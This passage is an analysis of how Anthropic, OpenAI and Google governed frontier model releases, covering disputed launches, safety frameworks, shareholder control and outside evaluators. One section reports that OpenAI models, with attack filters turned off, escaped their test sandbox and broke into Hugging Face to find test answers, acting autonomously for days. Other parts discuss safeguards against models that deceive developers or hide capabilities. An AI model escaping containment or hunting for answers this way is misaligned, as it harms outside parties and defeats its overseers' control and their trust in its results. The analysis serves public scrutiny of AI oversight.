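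The chief executive and the RSO, who announced the pause, could also end it once they were satisfied with the filters, without needing the board or the LTBT to agree. An outsider can check whether a new model has gone on general release, but would find it much harder to check whether the filters are good enough.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Nobody at Anthropic could override the US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The Commerce Department cited national security in its order. FLI describes Fable 5 as a safeguarded successor to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

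The order shows that an outside authority can quickly stop a frontier model that the company has approved. But it came days after the public release, so it could limit further use but not undo what people had already done with the model. The government also acted under export-control powers, which it can use without finding that Anthropic misjudged the residual risk or skipped a step in its own process. The suspension is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic's internal review worked.

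A government may also have its own interests. FLI recounts that Anthropic had earlier refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. FLI does not connect that dispute to the suspension. Still, the government that could take a product off the market was also a customer whose demand Anthropic had refused, so its independence from Anthropic did not make it neutral.

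### How independent the overseers are

SaferAI gives Anthropic 75% for having an oversight body outside the board, and every other company 10% or less. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) received deployment decisions and the reports behind them before Anthropic went ahead, but the passages SaferAI quotes don't give the trust power to block those decisions. The score mainly reflects that the body exists, has a defined role and sees the evidence.

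Anthropic's filing to go public, dated 26 October 2026, gives a better idea of who controls the company. Fortune described the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The LTBT's trustees cannot directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a holding company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the board seats the LTBT fills. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

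Public shareholders get almost no control, which should protect safety decisions from investors who want faster releases. The trustees hold no shares directly, which also helps because they don't profit directly from a launch.

The arrangement does less to separate the overseers from the founders. Amodei is one of the seven, so the chief executive who decides on releases also shares control of most shareholder votes. The directors the LTBT elects could still remove him or block a release. The trust's power to elect directors has no end date, but it can be amended, and if the founders' votes count towards an amendment, the founders could weaken the body that is meant to check them.

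## Disputed releases and whether companies followed their own process

Ratings of safety frameworks reveal little about whether companies follow them. Disputes over particular releases, in which critics compare what a company did with a rule or promise it had published, are better evidence. Critics tend to call all these cases violations, but sometimes the company has interpreted a rule loosely or changed it before it applied.

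### Two early cases at OpenAI

In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models for major risks before public release. That year, Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. According to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald in June 2024, some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had heard that Microsoft didn't get the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch once it learned of the tests. Microsoft denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model.

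Microsoft later changed its account. In an August 2024 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, US lawmakers Warren and Trahan (2024) cited Microsoft's admission that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before the board's safety approval. On that evidence, Microsoft broke the rule requiring the board's approval. Microsoft had the model, so it could launch without asking. Warren and Trahan also asked OpenAI for a flowchart showing who could veto a release and when someone else could overrule them.

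The India test was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to briefly fire Altman in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. In testimony jurors heard in May 2026, Tasha McCauley, then a director, said the board "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", the Piedmont Exedra reported. Directors can't oversee releases well if they rely on an executive they don't trust for information.

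GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big test of OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework. The framework required tests for catastrophic risks, and the Safety Advisory Group received a scorecard of the results. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, testers compressed the evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three people who spoke anonymously to the Post.

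OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners". A member of its preparedness team said a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team had warned the SAG it would have limited time to analyse the results. Leaders had also agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. None of the people quoted identified a required test that OpenAI skipped, so the company seems to have read the rule loosely, completing the steps but giving its reviewers little time to find a reason to object.

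### Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had promised the White House in July 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models, including their safety evaluations. It had also agreed to the transparency part of the Seoul pledge.

On 25 March 2025, Google made the model available to anyone for free without publishing information about safety testing, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. The following week, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental". In April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had violated both promises.

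Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It published a six-page model card later that month and promised a fuller technical report once the final version was available. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called the card's information on safety evaluations "meager".

In August, 60 UK parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter organised by PauseAI, which accused Google of a "failure to honour" its international commitments, according to TIME. They wanted a specific timeline for publishing safety evaluations of future models, and objected that Google would not confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part in testing. Google told Fortune (2025) that it was fulfilling its Seoul commitments and that the institute and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5. In that statement, Google did not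 say whether the institute had tested the model before its release.

Google read its promises loosely. Calling a model "experimental" might justify delaying its report if only a few testers can use it, but anyone could use this one. The case for an outright breach is weaker under the Seoul pledge, which sets no deadline for reporting on an individual model and doesn't require outside testing. The missing model card doesn't show that Google skipped its internal approval, but without it, outsiders had almost nothing with which to check the company's decision in the first weeks after launch.

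### Anthropic's security standard before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft. The company's policy required these protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had made the security part of ASL-3 easier to meet. The standard had made an explicit exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 of the policy widened the exception to cover "sophisticated insiders", a change Anthropic called "a minor revision" to a footnote.

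Critics doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic counted any employee with access to systems that process model weights as a sophisticated insider, and outsiders didn't know how many employees that included. If it included a large share of the staff, the company no longer had to protect the weights against many of the people best placed to steal them. The critics welcomed the new protections but accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them.

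Anthropic published its revision of the ASL-3 standard before it launched Opus 4, so the launch was not a breach. The critics did not allege that the model fell short of the revised standard. Anthropic also said it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, before it was sure that the model needed it. This makes it less likely that the company had to weaken the standard to launch.

But the timing still matters, because when Anthropic announced that it had activated stronger protections, few readers would have known that it had relaxed part of the standard the week before. Its original 2023 policy had also promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time a model reached ASL-3. When a journalist pointed out that the current policy contained no such definition, a spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The main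 version history did not explicitly mention the removal of this promise. An outsider checking whether Anthropic kept its word therefore has to compare old versions of the policy line by line.

### OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, is the most serious of the later cases because violating the framework could also have violated California's SB 53.

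The rule in force, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires tighter security and safeguards against misuse by outsiders for a model rated High in cybersecurity. If OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally, the framework also requires safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The wording left some doubt about when the misalignment safeguards applied. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong when the framework came out in April 2025, concluded that a High rating in cybersecurity "probably" triggered them.

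GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main hacking evaluations, which covered professional-level hacking puzzles, known types of flaw in real web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

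The Midas Project alleged within days that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI responded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only to models that combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the SAG, agreed.

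If OpenAI's account is right, the SAG accepted the argument for leaving the safeguards out, which suggests that OpenAI's leadership did not override the group. The company has published the SAG's conclusion, but outsiders can't see how the group reached it or whether any members disagreed.

OpenAI's defence has two weaknesses. The company set out its narrower reading in the system card, which it published with the model, so nobody outside could have questioned that reading before the launch. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the original documents didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It applied the cybersecurity safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous, but left out the misalignment safeguards because the model had not demonstrated autonomy. Yet OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure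 autonomy, and in the same system card it credited the model with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons".

The legal question is unresolved. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI appears at least to have interpreted its framework's rule loosely.

### The Hugging Face breach

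The dispute resumed in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

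The models reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that they clearly had the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had said was missing in February, and asked where the safeguards were. His question is a good one for the newer models, because OpenAI had also rated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. The models' behavior is weaker evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, a less advanced model released five months earlier.

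Several critics also argued that the unreleased model had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston acknowledged that the definition left room for dispute, since it requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). It said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report. Whether OpenAI should have halted development also remains unresolved. In its account of its response to critical cyber capabilities, the company later described how it monitors Astra for misalignment in all agentic uses, including training and evaluation.

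SB 53 did little to bring the incident to light. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, companies have to report only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. A company may therefore not have to tell the state about a serious failure during testing.

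### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. No release is known to have broken that promise while it was in force.

Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also argued that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments or the rest of the industry.

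According to KQED's summary, FLI objects that companies including Anthropic retreated from such promises while publicly suggesting they were open to pausing. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little. But the promise was valuable to outsiders mainly because it applied even when it was hard to keep, and a company that withdraws such a promise as it becomes harder to keep gives them less reason to trust the next one.

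Anthropic's old policy might soon have forced a hard decision. Shortly before rewriting it, the company wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently that its models had reached one of its capability thresholds, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Under the new policy, Anthropic can still pause, as it did with general releases in November 2026, but it has much more freedom to decide when.

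### What outsiders can check from inside

In several of these disputes, the public learned what had happened inside a company from people who had left or who spoke anonymously. In a more recent case, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026. According to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, 2026), he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

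Robinson's criticism deserves attention because outsiders rely heavily on the reports he was responsible for. But his claim that the culture is broken is hard to check against a framework. OpenAI's reply is just as hard to check unless the company says which releases it delayed and who decided to delay them.

Anthropic's yearly third-party procedural reviews come closer to testing whether the company followed its process, and could reveal a missing approval or a late report. When Anthropic announced version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late.

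In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, METR examined the company's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

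Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk assessment led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for giving reviewers unredacted material. However, METR tested the reasoning behind the assessment and did not audit who had approved each release.

Anthropic has since given METR much closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

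Anthropic compares the six to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison fits their access better than their power, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it is doing, while METR can only report what it finds. Employee-like access may also be limited for release decisions, since not all Anthropic employees receive unredacted Risk Reports. To check a release approval properly, METR's staff would need to see the full report and the record of what the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided.

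OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It described the agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These assessors can examine release approvals only if the agreed scope includes them. OpenAI does not promise to disclose whether its leadership has rejected advice from its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but an assessor with that access could find out. OpenAI might still redact the advice as confidential, and if the report were delayed, the public might not see it until well after the model's release.
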